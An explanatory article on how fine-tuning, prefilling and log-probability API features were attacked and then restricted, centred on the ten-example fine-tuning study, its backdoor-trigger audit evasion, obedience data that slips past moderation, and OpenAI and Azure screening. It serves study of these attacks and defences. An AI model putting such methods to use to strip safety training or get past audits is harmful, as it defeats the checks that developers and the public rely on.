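# Restrictions on fine-tuning, prefilling and log-probability access after published attacks

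## What a model API lets customers change and see

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. Most people use one through a chat window, while businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a developer's model and receive replies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three large sellers of API access, have between them also let customers train a model further on their own examples (fine-tuning), write the opening words of its answer (prefilling), and read the probabilities behind each word (log-probability access). From 2023 on, researchers published attacks that used these features to weaken a model's safety training or extract information the developer had kept secret. Over the same years, developers moderated, narrowed or withdrew the features. Judging whether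 the attacks caused these changes takes evidence and some knowledge of how the features work.

### From scores to words

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. A real vocabulary is large: 32,000 tokens for LLaMA, a model from Meta, and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The arithmetic is the same with four. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, take the unfinished sentence "So long and thanks for" and suppose that only "all", "the", "your" and "that" can follow. The network gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit: 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A logit can be any number and means little until a function called softmax turns the whole set into probabilities:

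pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and exp raises e (about 2.718) to that power. The four exponentials are 3.320, 2.460, 1.105 and 0.607, which sum to about 7.49. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "all" about 44% of the time. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

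A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. For "all" it is −0.81. A value of 0 means certainty, and the further a value lies below 0, the less likely the token. Logarithms are convenient because the logprobs of successive tokens add up to the logprob of the whole reply. The logprobs of "all" and "the" differ by 0.3, as their logits do, because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum. So a customer who can read the logprobs of a set of tokens knows their logits, except for a constant added to all of them.

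Some APIs also let the customer change the scores. In OpenAI's version, called logit bias, the customer picks a token and a number between −100 and 100, and the API adds the number to that token's logit before the softmax. In the table, "that" has a bias of 2 and the other tokens have none.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Logit after bias | Probability after bias | Logprob after bias |
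|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.81 | 1.2 | 0.29 | −1.23 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.11 | 0.9 | 0.22 | −1.53 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.91 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −2.33 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −2.51 | 1.5 | 0.39 | −0.93 |

The least likely token has become the most likely. The other tokens' logits are unchanged, but their probabilities fall because the denominator has grown from 7.49 to 11.37. The ratios between those probabilities stay the same, so "all" is 1.35 times as likely as "the" before and after.

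Everyday uses of logit bias are generally harmless. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, a bias of −100 bans the word "time", and the model continues "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary". For a microwave recipe website, a bias of 5 on "microwave" worked well, while 1 often had no effect and 10 made the word appear too often.

Customers wanted logprobs mainly for classification. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, a model classifies news headlines as technology, politics, sports or art. For a headline about a tennis champion who joins a symphony orchestra, "Art" gets a logprob of −0.028, or a probability of 97%, while "Sports" gets about 1.4%. A business can accept labels above some threshold automatically and send the rest to a person. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* recommends the same approach to Gemini users, with an example threshold of 90% and a second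 check that flags cases where the top two choices have similar probabilities. These probabilities measure the model's certainty, and OpenAI warned that they do not show whether the answer is right.

### Refusals, and the training customers can add

Jurafsky and Martin divide the development of a chat model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns to answer questions and follow commands from examples that pair an instruction with a good response. In preference alignment, the developer takes a request with two possible answers, one of which is marked as better, usually by people, and trains the model to produce that one. Safety training is the part of this process that trains a model to refuse harmful requests. In the textbook's example, a user asks for help embezzling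 money, and the preferred answer is a refusal that describes embezzlement as a felony.

A model writes a refusal token by token, like any other output. It refuses because training has raised the scores of the tokens that begin a refusal when a request looks harmful. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, since every exponential is positive, so a compliant answer stays possible in principle but becomes very unlikely. Developers can also put filters around a model, but safety training on its own only changes probabilities, so anything else that changes them can also change whether the model refuses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse.

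Fine-tuning resumes the training of a finished model on new examples. Jurafsky and Martin mention adapting a model to legal or medical text as a typical use. API customers often wanted smaller changes. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, which announced fine-tuning for that model in August 2023, says test customers had used it to make the model follow instructions (such as always answering in German), reliably produce JSON (a structured format that other programs can read), and write in a brand's voice. Some testers shortened their prompts by up to 90% because the tuned model no longer needed the same instructions with every request.

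According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer only uploads a file of at least ten examples, though the company recommends starting with fifty. OpenAI then updates the model's weights on its own machines and gives the customer the name of a new model to send requests to. The mix of examples affects refusals as well as style. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warned that if 60% of the answers in a training file are refusals, when only 5% should be in real use, the tuned model will refuse far too often. A customer can therefore change how readily a model answers without intending to, and nothing in the mechanism prevents a change toward fewer refusals.

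While such a job runs, the customer can follow its progress through the training loss. For each token in an example, the loss is the logprob that the model gave to the correct next token, with the minus sign removed. If the sentence above continues with "all", the loss is 0.81, and if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.51. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its scores, to reduce the average loss. Customers watch the loss to see whether the examples are having any effect, and compare it with the loss on examples held back from training to check whether the model has only memorised the training examples. The OpenAI guide shows a sample loss of 0.134 on held-back examples, equivalent to a typical probability of about 87% for each correct token. The loss is therefore an average of the model's logprobs, with the sign reversed, on text that the customer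 chose.

Prefilling lets a customer supply the first words of the model's reply without training the model. Those words steer the rest of the reply because the model picks each token based on all the text so far. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, has an example that asks for the Greek name of the Sun and gives three lettered options. The prefilled answer ends just after an opening parenthesis, so the next token is almost certain to be a letter. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended the technique. Prefilling an opening curly bracket made Claude, the company's model, return only JSON, with no introductory remarks. Prefilling a character's name in square brackets kept the model playing Sherlock Holmes fifty turns into a conversation, whereas without it the reply had lapsed into "As an AI assistant".

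### What the holder of the weights can do

Developers choose to offer all of these features while keeping the model itself. According to Carlini and colleagues, customers send in tokens and get back some information about the output, but the internal computation stays hidden. They write that developers cite two reasons for this secrecy, competition, because the models are expensive to train, and safety, because attackers do better when they know more. When the paper was written, OpenAI let a customer apply a bias to at most 300 tokens and returned logprobs for no more than the five likeliest tokens at each position. Companies also charge by the token and cap the number of requests, which makes methods that need many queries slower and more expensive.

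These limits do not apply to people who have a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded a LLaMA model can compute the logit of every token in the vocabulary, train the model on any examples without a company's checks, and start a reply with any words. Meta cannot take those abilities back. API restrictions therefore protect only models whose weights the developer has kept private, but the developer can impose them on every customer at once and without explanation.

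### Telling a response from a coincidence

Some of the better evidence on why developers act comes from responsible disclosure, a long-established practice in computer security in which researchers tell a company privately about a weakness and give it time to act before they publish. Carlini and colleagues shared their attack with every service they knew to be vulnerable, and with several popular services that were not, in case a variant would work there. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. Researchers who disclose attacks this way learn things that outsiders do not, such as what the company accepted as a genuine problem. However, the company may change its API before the paper appears, and a reader who compares publication dates with product changes would then wrongly conclude that the attack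 did not cause the change.

Three labels describe how firmly the evidence ties a restriction to an attack. A restriction is a *stated response* if the developer attributes it to an attack or a kind of abuse. It is a *reported response* if the researchers who disclosed the attack make the attribution. It is an *unexplained change* if it followed an attack but no source gives the attack as the reason.

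A developer's own statement that it was responding to an attack is the strongest of these kinds of evidence, because the developer knows its reasons. But a company that mentions only abuse in general has not confirmed that any particular paper influenced it, and it may be more comfortable announcing a safety reason than a commercial one. Researchers who report a response have usually corresponded with the company, but they know only what it told them, and they have some interest in having made a difference. When a company does not explain a change, the attack may still have been decisive, but the public record does not show whether it was.

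Dates alone are a poor substitute for a company's stated reasons. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it also announced that it would close an older fine-tuning endpoint, the address to which customers' software sent tuning requests, on 4 January 2024. It was closing the endpoint because it had built a replacement that was easier to extend. Someone who had only the dates could wrongly attribute the closure to an attack on fine-tuning published in the months between.

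Cost can produce the same pattern of restrictions, with less documentation. A developer that offers fine-tuning has to keep customers' tuned models available and retest each feature whenever it releases a new model. Dropping a feature that few customers use may make sense with or without an attack.

Protection against copying is the hardest motive to separate from safety because both can lead a developer to restrict the same features. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI shows customers how to do this with its own models, by collecting good answers from GPT-4.1 and fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on them. A competitor could do much the same with answers it bought, and logprobs would make the copying more efficient. In the four-token example, the reply contains only the word "all", but the logprobs show the probability the model assigned to each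 of the four candidates. A developer that stops returning logprobs may be trying to prevent copying, jailbreaks, or both.

If a company removes only the setting that an attack relied on and leaves related settings alone, coincidence is less likely. But if that setting helps both people who jailbreak models and people who copy them, we cannot tell from the restriction alone which group the company was worried about. The change remains unexplained until the developer or the researchers give a reason.

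## OpenAI's first fine-tuning safeguards and the ten-example study (2023)

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 22 August 2023, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). In a short passage on safety in its announcement, OpenAI promised to filter customers' training data with its Moderation API, a classifier for text such as hate speech and threats, and a system that used GPT-4, its strongest model at the time. These filters would detect examples that conflicted with OpenAI's safety standards, so that a tuned model would keep the original's safety features.

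OpenAI therefore moderated training data from the day the fine-tuning service launched. The study that made fine-tuning attacks widely known came out about six weeks later, on 5 October, so it cannot be the reason OpenAI began screening uploads, though it did test the screening. OpenAI had published no figures on how many harmful examples its filters caught, and its announcement did not mention any check on the fine-tuned model.

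### The models, the training sets and the results

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues attacked the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo using only the access OpenAI gave any customer. They could upload a training file and choose the number of epochs, or passes through the file. They repeated the experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download.

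The researchers used three kinds of training set. The openly harmful set had 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each with an answer that complied. For the obedience set, they wrote ten conversations by hand that trained the model to put obedience first but contained no harmful content. The ordinary sets were the kind of data that a customer with no bad intentions might choose. They used about 50,000 examples from Alpaca and 14,600 from Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also used 80,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs text with images, but only on the Llama model.

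To measure the damage, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5, a strict attack success rate that excludes hedged or partial answers.

| Training set | Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
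|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 10 | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 1 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

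The "before" figures vary because each training set came with its own standing instructions to the model. For each set, the researchers gave the untuned and tuned models the same instructions, so the instructions do not explain the difference between the two models' results.

Ten harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety nearly as much as a hundred. The obedience set needed more passes, producing a harmfulness rate of 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. The tuned models also remained useful, which matters to an attacker who wants competent answers. On MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored out of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on a hundred harmful examples, compared with 6.68 after training on Alpaca.

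The reliability of these scores is open to question because one OpenAI model was grading another. Four of the researchers rated 400 replies themselves and compared their ratings with GPT-4's, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was moderate on the five-point scale (0.54) and strong when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful (0.79), so the exact rates are less certain than their decimals suggest. The large effects also appeared in a different test, which used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and a simple search for refusal phrases instead of GPT-4's ratings. On that test, the model trained on a hundred harmful examples complied 85.0% of the time and the obedience-trained model 86.9%. The results for ordinary data depend more on the test. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with 5.2% of the AdvBench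 requests, compared with 16.1% of the researchers' own set.

### What the training cost

Qi and colleagues put the price of the ten-example job at less than $0.20. They did not publish token counts, but OpenAI's price list gives an upper limit. Training cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, and OpenAI charged for every token once per epoch. In the company's own example, a file of 100,000 tokens trained for three epochs comes to 300,000 tokens, or $2.40. The same arithmetic backwards, for a job of five epochs, gives:

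- $0.20 ÷ $0.008 × 1,000 = 25,000 tokens charged
- 25,000 ÷ 5 epochs = 5,000 tokens in the file
- 5,000 ÷ 10 examples = 500 tokens per example

Each example, request and answer together, averaged fewer than 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. At that length, a hundred examples would have cost less than $2. Testing whether the attack had worked probably cost more than the attack itself, because OpenAI charged $0.016 per 1,000 tokens that a tuned model wrote, and 330 test replies of 500 tokens each would have cost $2.64. Ten examples was also the minimum OpenAI accepted in a training file.

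### Why so few examples were enough

In the same team's 2024 policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues point out that the tuned model would help with tasks absent from its fine-tuning data, such as writing malware. They conclude that tuning mostly removes guardrails and reveals behaviour the model already had. Safety training had only made that behaviour unlikely, and reversing a preference takes far less data than teaching a skill.

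The training loss is part of the reason. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to a refusal as the opening of its reply to a harmful request, and 1% to a compliant opening. If a training example contains the compliant opening, the loss there is −ln(0.01), or 4.61. For an ordinary example whose next token the model already expects with 90% probability, the loss is 0.11. Training raises the correct token's logit with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is 0.99 for the harmful example and 0.10 for the ordinary one, so fine-tuning on compliant examples pushes hardest against firm refusals. The two openings become equally likely once the gap between their logits, initially ln(99) or about 4.6, has closed.

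Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples also made Llama-2-7b-Chat comply with harmful requests it had not seen, probably because all ten examples showed compliance, and a change in the weights that lowers the loss on all of them is likely to favour compliance in general. Training updated the model's weights only five times, processing all ten examples together in each of five epochs, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, later traced much of the weakness to the first few tokens of a reply, a finding that also bears on prefilling.

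The damage from ordinary data is harder to explain, since the Alpaca and Dolly datasets contain no harmful requests. The paper offers two explanations and does not choose between them. Training on new material may overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Alternatively, helpfulness and caution may conflict, so that training in one weakens the other.

To imitate a customer who takes no precautions, the researchers had removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, so the model saw tens of thousands of direct answers and hardly any refusals. Training on the original files might have weakened its safety less. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and smaller batches of examples, the harmfulness rate rose from 16.1% to 46.4%. Extra epochs did not raise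 the rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on Alpaca fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five, and the researchers think this was probably because overtraining lowered the quality of the model's answers, including the harmful ones.

In both models, ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. The researchers suspect that developers had supplied fewer safety examples in those categories, but could not check this.

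### What the filters caught

As far as the researchers knew, none of their uploads triggered OpenAI's moderation. They then tested several filters separately on the hundred openly harmful examples. The Moderation API flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Of two other tools for detecting abusive text, Perspective flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. These tools look for toxic or explicit language, so they can miss politely worded advice on committing fraud.

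The researchers' own GPT-4 judge gave all hundred examples the highest harmfulness score, so a filter that used GPT-4 could have rejected the whole file. OpenAI had said in August that it was running such a filter. The researchers guessed that OpenAI had set its system to reject fewer examples than theirs would. That seems plausible, because every false alarm blocks a paying customer, but OpenAI did not publish its threshold.

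A stricter threshold would not have stopped the obedience set, because its ten examples, read individually, contain no harmful content to detect. None of the filters the researchers tried flagged any of them, and neither did their GPT-4 judge. *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, a commentary on the study in Interconnects, called it surprising that these examples weakened the model about as much as the openly harmful ones did, and predicted that the attack would be hard to mitigate. Qi and colleagues also warned that an attacker might search ordinary, harmless datasets for those that weaken refusals most, and a filter would find nothing harmful in any single example from them.

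### The defences the researchers tried

A company that runs the training can add its own examples to a customer's file. Qi and colleagues tested this by mixing in varying numbers of harmful requests paired with refusals before tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the number of added refusals in brackets.

| Customer's data | None added | Smallest addition | Middle addition | Largest addition | Untuned model |
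|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) | 1.8% |
| 10 obedience examples | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) | 0% |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 examples | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) | 5.5% |

Every addition of refusals to the fine-tuning data made the model safer, but none fully restored its original safety. The proportion of refusals seems to have mattered against the two attacks. Ten refusals made little difference when mixed with a hundred harmful examples, but removed most of the damage when mixed with ten obedience examples. On Alpaca, increasing the addition from 500 to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

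A company could add more refusals to the training data, but the researchers did not measure how that would affect an honest customer's model. OpenAI's warning about files with too many refusals gives some reason for concern. Customers would be unlikely to accept one refusal for every example of their own.

Another defence is to test each tuned model on harmful requests and withhold it if it fails. The researchers showed that an attacker could evade this audit with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a hundred harmful examples that contained a secret phrase and a hundred refusals of requests without the phrase. On the ordinary test the model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2%, close enough to the original model's 1.8% that an auditor would probably pass it. With the phrase added to the same requests, the rate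 was 63.3%. In the same attack without a trigger, the hundred refusals had held the rate to 23.0%, so the trigger weakened that defence as well as the audit.

The study did not test the other proposals, such as training models from the start so that their safety behaviour is harder to undo. Henderson and colleagues concluded that no existing mitigation was foolproof. They thought a company that keeps its weights private might in time develop better defences than one that publishes them, though possibly with less privacy for customers, since it might have to inspect all their data. Until then, they wanted companies to warn customers that a model's guardrails may not survive fine-tuning. They gave the example of a school app whose maker assumes the tuned model is still as cautious as the original.

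The brief also responded to OpenAI's policy position that models like GPT-3.5 should not count as high-risk if the developer excludes dangerous uses in its guidelines, checks for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. Henderson and colleagues argued that a fine-tuning API brings a closed model's risks much closer to those of an open one. Their results support this for fine-tuning as OpenAI offered it in 2023, but less well for closed models in general, because a company can still tighten its filters or close the service.

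### Whether the study changed the service

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. OpenAI had also given them research credits for its API. The researchers wrote that OpenAI might deploy some mitigations that had not been in place during the experiments, as a result of the disclosure and continuing discussions. They did not name any mitigations or report that OpenAI had deployed any. In the peer-reviewed version, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) still wrote only about what OpenAI "may" do with the findings.

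This evidence does not confirm that the study had any effect on the service. The only safeguards OpenAI had announced predated the attack, and the researchers described a change they expected but did not claim to have seen it. OpenAI may well have tightened its filters that autumn, but only a customer whose file had passed in September and failed in November would have noticed a new threshold. OpenAI's fuller accounts of its screening date from 2024 onwards.

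OpenAI continued to develop its fine-tuning product after the study. In April 2024 it added features that gave customers more control over their training jobs, and it wrote in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the launch. The announcement shows no sign that OpenAI had narrowed GPT-3.5 fine-tuning, which suggests that the study did not prompt it to do so.

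### GPT-4 under restricted access

In August 2023 OpenAI promised fine-tuning for GPT-4 "this fall", but in November, at its first developer conference, it introduced only an experimental access programme. OpenAI explained that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before tuning brought a meaningful improvement. Developers already tuning GPT-3.5 would get the option to apply as the quality and safety of GPT-4 tuning improved.

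Two research groups showed that GPT-4 had the same weakness. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, reported getting past its refusals 95% of the time after training on as few as 340 examples. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, found that 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could remove its core safeguards. Because the groups used different data and tests, their results do not show whether GPT-4 was harder to break than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

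OpenAI gave disappointing results from tuning as its main reason for the restricted release. It mentioned safety only in general terms, without referring to an attack or to any kind of abuse. The ten-example study could have played a part, since it had appeared a month earlier and OpenAI had seen it before that. But OpenAI did not link the restriction to the study, and the commercial explanation may be sufficient by itself. The two GPT-4 papers cannot explain the restriction, because both groups needed access to a service that OpenAI had already restricted.

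Later events fit that explanation fairly well, since access widened as the results improved, although better safeguards that OpenAI did not describe could have produced the same sequence. By April 2024 OpenAI's staff were tuning GPT-4 with selected customers. One of them, the South Korean phone company SK Telecom, wanted better customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported a 35% improvement in the quality of conversation summaries and a rise in satisfaction scores from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. Around May, GPT-4 fine-tuning entered public preview on Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.

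All of these results are dated and do not show how a current model or filter would perform. OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues attacked, and in May 2026 it closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. Anyone who kept a copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat can still fine-tune it on any data.

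## How OpenAI screens training data and tuned models (2024–2026)

On 20 August 2024 OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o, its main model at the time, to developers on every paid plan. It had promised a year earlier to filter training data. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) added that the company continuously ran automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. OpenAI is now winding the platform down. For customers who can still start jobs, it checks the uploaded file, the finished model before the customer may use it, and the model in use.

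### The uploaded file

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide explains how the company tests a finished model but not how it screens the training file, so the best descriptions of the screening come from researchers whose files were rejected. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that OpenAI ran a moderation model on each row and rejected the whole file if any row was flagged. When they submitted an openly harmful file for GPT-4, OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of it and the job did not run. In autumn 2023, Qi and colleagues had uploaded a hundred openly harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo without triggering anything, as far as they knew. The two teams used different data and models, but their results differ enough to suggest that OpenAI had tightened the filter.

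By 2025 customers were seeing a looser rule. According to the error message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a file could be rejected because it contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it was intended to create outputs that would violate them. "Too many" implies that one violating example was not enough for rejection, but the message gave no number.

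Customers cannot work out the limit for rejecting a file with the public Moderation API either. The developer who started the thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* ran every example through it and found almost nothing flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file. Conversely, in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tuned several models through OpenAI's API on material from HelpSteer, a public collection of helpful answers. The Moderation API flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a rambling passage about death, yet OpenAI accepted the files.

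It is hard to show that attack research led OpenAI to tighten this first check, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers have linked the stricter filter to a paper. Two later observations suggest that OpenAI was not responding directly to Qi and colleagues. The developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* reported that a file OpenAI rejected for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models could still be used to train GPT-3.5, the model family that Qi and colleagues had attacked. And about two years after the ten-example obedience attack was published, Egler and colleagues repeated it on a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI accepted the data, and the attack still worked. OpenAI seems to have reserved its stricter screening for newer models.

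### The finished model

The second check starts when training ends. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a developer posted the log of a job on GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds and trained the model in about 47 minutes. The log recorded the new model and the start of an evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies in the same second. Eleven minutes later, a step named refusals_v3 hit an internal error and restarted. It restarted again half an hour later, and then the job failed. The name suggests the third version of a test of whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests, though OpenAI's guide does not use that name.

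The guide does list the 13 categories in which OpenAI assesses a tuned model's behaviour:

| Subject | Categories |
|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | hate; threatening hate; threatening harassment |
| Self-harm | instructions or encouragement; stated intent |
| Sexual content | sexual content; sexual content involving minors |
| Violence and crime | violence; advice on illicit acts |
| Matters that the guide defines only by reference to OpenAI's policies | advice; propaganda; sensitive data; highly sensitive data |

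OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance and does not publish it. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. The customer can also retrieve the results through the API, and the guide suggests using them to decide what to retrain. Deciding what to retrain is difficult for the four categories in the last row because "advice", for example, means advice "that violates our policies".

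The case for calling this check a response to abuse is stronger than it is for the file filter. When OpenAI announced its tests of tuned models in August 2024, it said they were meant to make sure that nobody was misusing the models, though this referred only to misuse in general.

The timing would allow for a more specific influence. Halawi and colleagues worked within OpenAI's programme for outside testers and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publishing in June 2024. OpenAI's acknowledgements for the GPT-4o launch include Eric Wallace, one of the paper's co-authors, so the launch team very probably knew about the attack. But OpenAI was about to offer a stronger model to every paying developer, which was reason enough to test the tuned models, and Microsoft had announced a similar test for its own customers in May.

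### The model in use

OpenAI documents its monitoring mostly for untuned models. Its developer guide *Safety checks* says the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to GPT-5. It can also hold back a reply while it runs further checks. If developers attach an identifier to each of their users, OpenAI may block only the offending user instead of the whole account.

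These rules cover GPT-5 and later models, while the fine-tuning guide offers supervised tuning only for GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. OpenAI commits to less for tuned models. It runs safety checks on all of them and monitors their usage. OpenAI says the GPT-5 rules address suspicious biological or chemical activity, a kind of abuse that does not depend on fine-tuning.

### What false rejections cost

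Customers may have to delete training data to get a rejected file accepted. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a developer described cutting a file from 120 examples to 15, barely above OpenAI's minimum, before OpenAI would accept it for GPT-4o mini. The developer had removed everything the Moderation API scored above 0.001 in any category, then manually deleted a few lines that mentioned politics.

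Developers also lose time when a model fails after training. The developer with the refusals_v3 error had waited about an hour and a half by the time the third attempt began, and the log listed the cause as an internal error, not a policy violation. Others in the thread reported the same failure with different datasets, including one that its owner described as very benign. A later 2026 post, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, dated the first report to 12 February and noted that the service had recovered without an official explanation. Its author had since had three more jobs fail at the same step, on two different models. OpenAI had already created the tuned models before the jobs failed, but the developer could not tell whether they were usable. Failing the job when the evaluation breaks down is cautious on OpenAI's part, but it means that honest customers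 lose time too.

Results could also change between identical jobs. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer described rerunning an old job with the same data and settings. The first model had passed OpenAI's evaluation, but the second failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update and suggested waiting a day or two. The same reply appeared in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where developers with unrelated data had received errors for hate, illicit and sexual content. One of them asked for a release note explaining the fault but did not get one.

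The file filter can also block customers who are trying to comply. One participant in the refusals_v3 discussion said that adding refusals to the training data should keep the tuned model cautious, as Qi and colleagues had found. But each refusal has to be paired with a harmful request, the participant said, and the first scan may reject the file because of those requests.

None of this shows how often OpenAI's rejections are mistaken. Of 30 discussions on one page of OpenAI's forum, last active between September 2025 and March 2026, six mention a safety or policy block in the title, including one about a set of mathematics problems. But customers whose jobs succeed have no reason to post, and OpenAI may have been right to reject some of the data behind the complaints.

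### The checks at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own checks on tuning jobs. On 21 May 2024, it announced automated evaluations of tuned models alongside the public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning (AliciaFrame, 2024, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*). AliciaFrame cited the risk from bad actors, so the stated reason was again abuse in general.

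According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, a fine-tuning job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, and the customer receives a message listing the types of harm. Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail this way, but OpenAI's fine-tuning guide contains no such promise. If the data passes, Microsoft evaluates the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

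Azure tells customers more about why a file failed. The error that Ayala (2025) posted to Microsoft's support forum in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* pointed to individual lines in the file. (RAI stands for "responsible AI".) This did not solve the problem, because Ayala's organisation needed the violent examples to train a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the check on training data still applied. The two companies' filters can also give different results. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes Azure rejecting a GPT-4o job for violence even though OpenAI's moderation tool had let the data through.

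Amazon's cloud service Bedrock made fine-tuning generally available for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model of that generation, on 1 November 2024 (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Bedrock was the only managed service on which customers could tune a Claude model. Anthropic claimed in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that its tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, and promised that training data would stay within the customer's own AWS environment.

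Outsiders can test a claim like that only by tuning the model and measuring the result. Qi and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt it, though they did not test Claude or Anthropic's technique. The promise about data appeals to businesses, but it may limit how closely Anthropic can inspect what they upload. Henderson and colleagues had predicted this tension between privacy and screening. Neither announcement attributes anything to an attack, so there is no restriction to explain here.

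### Harm that no single example shows

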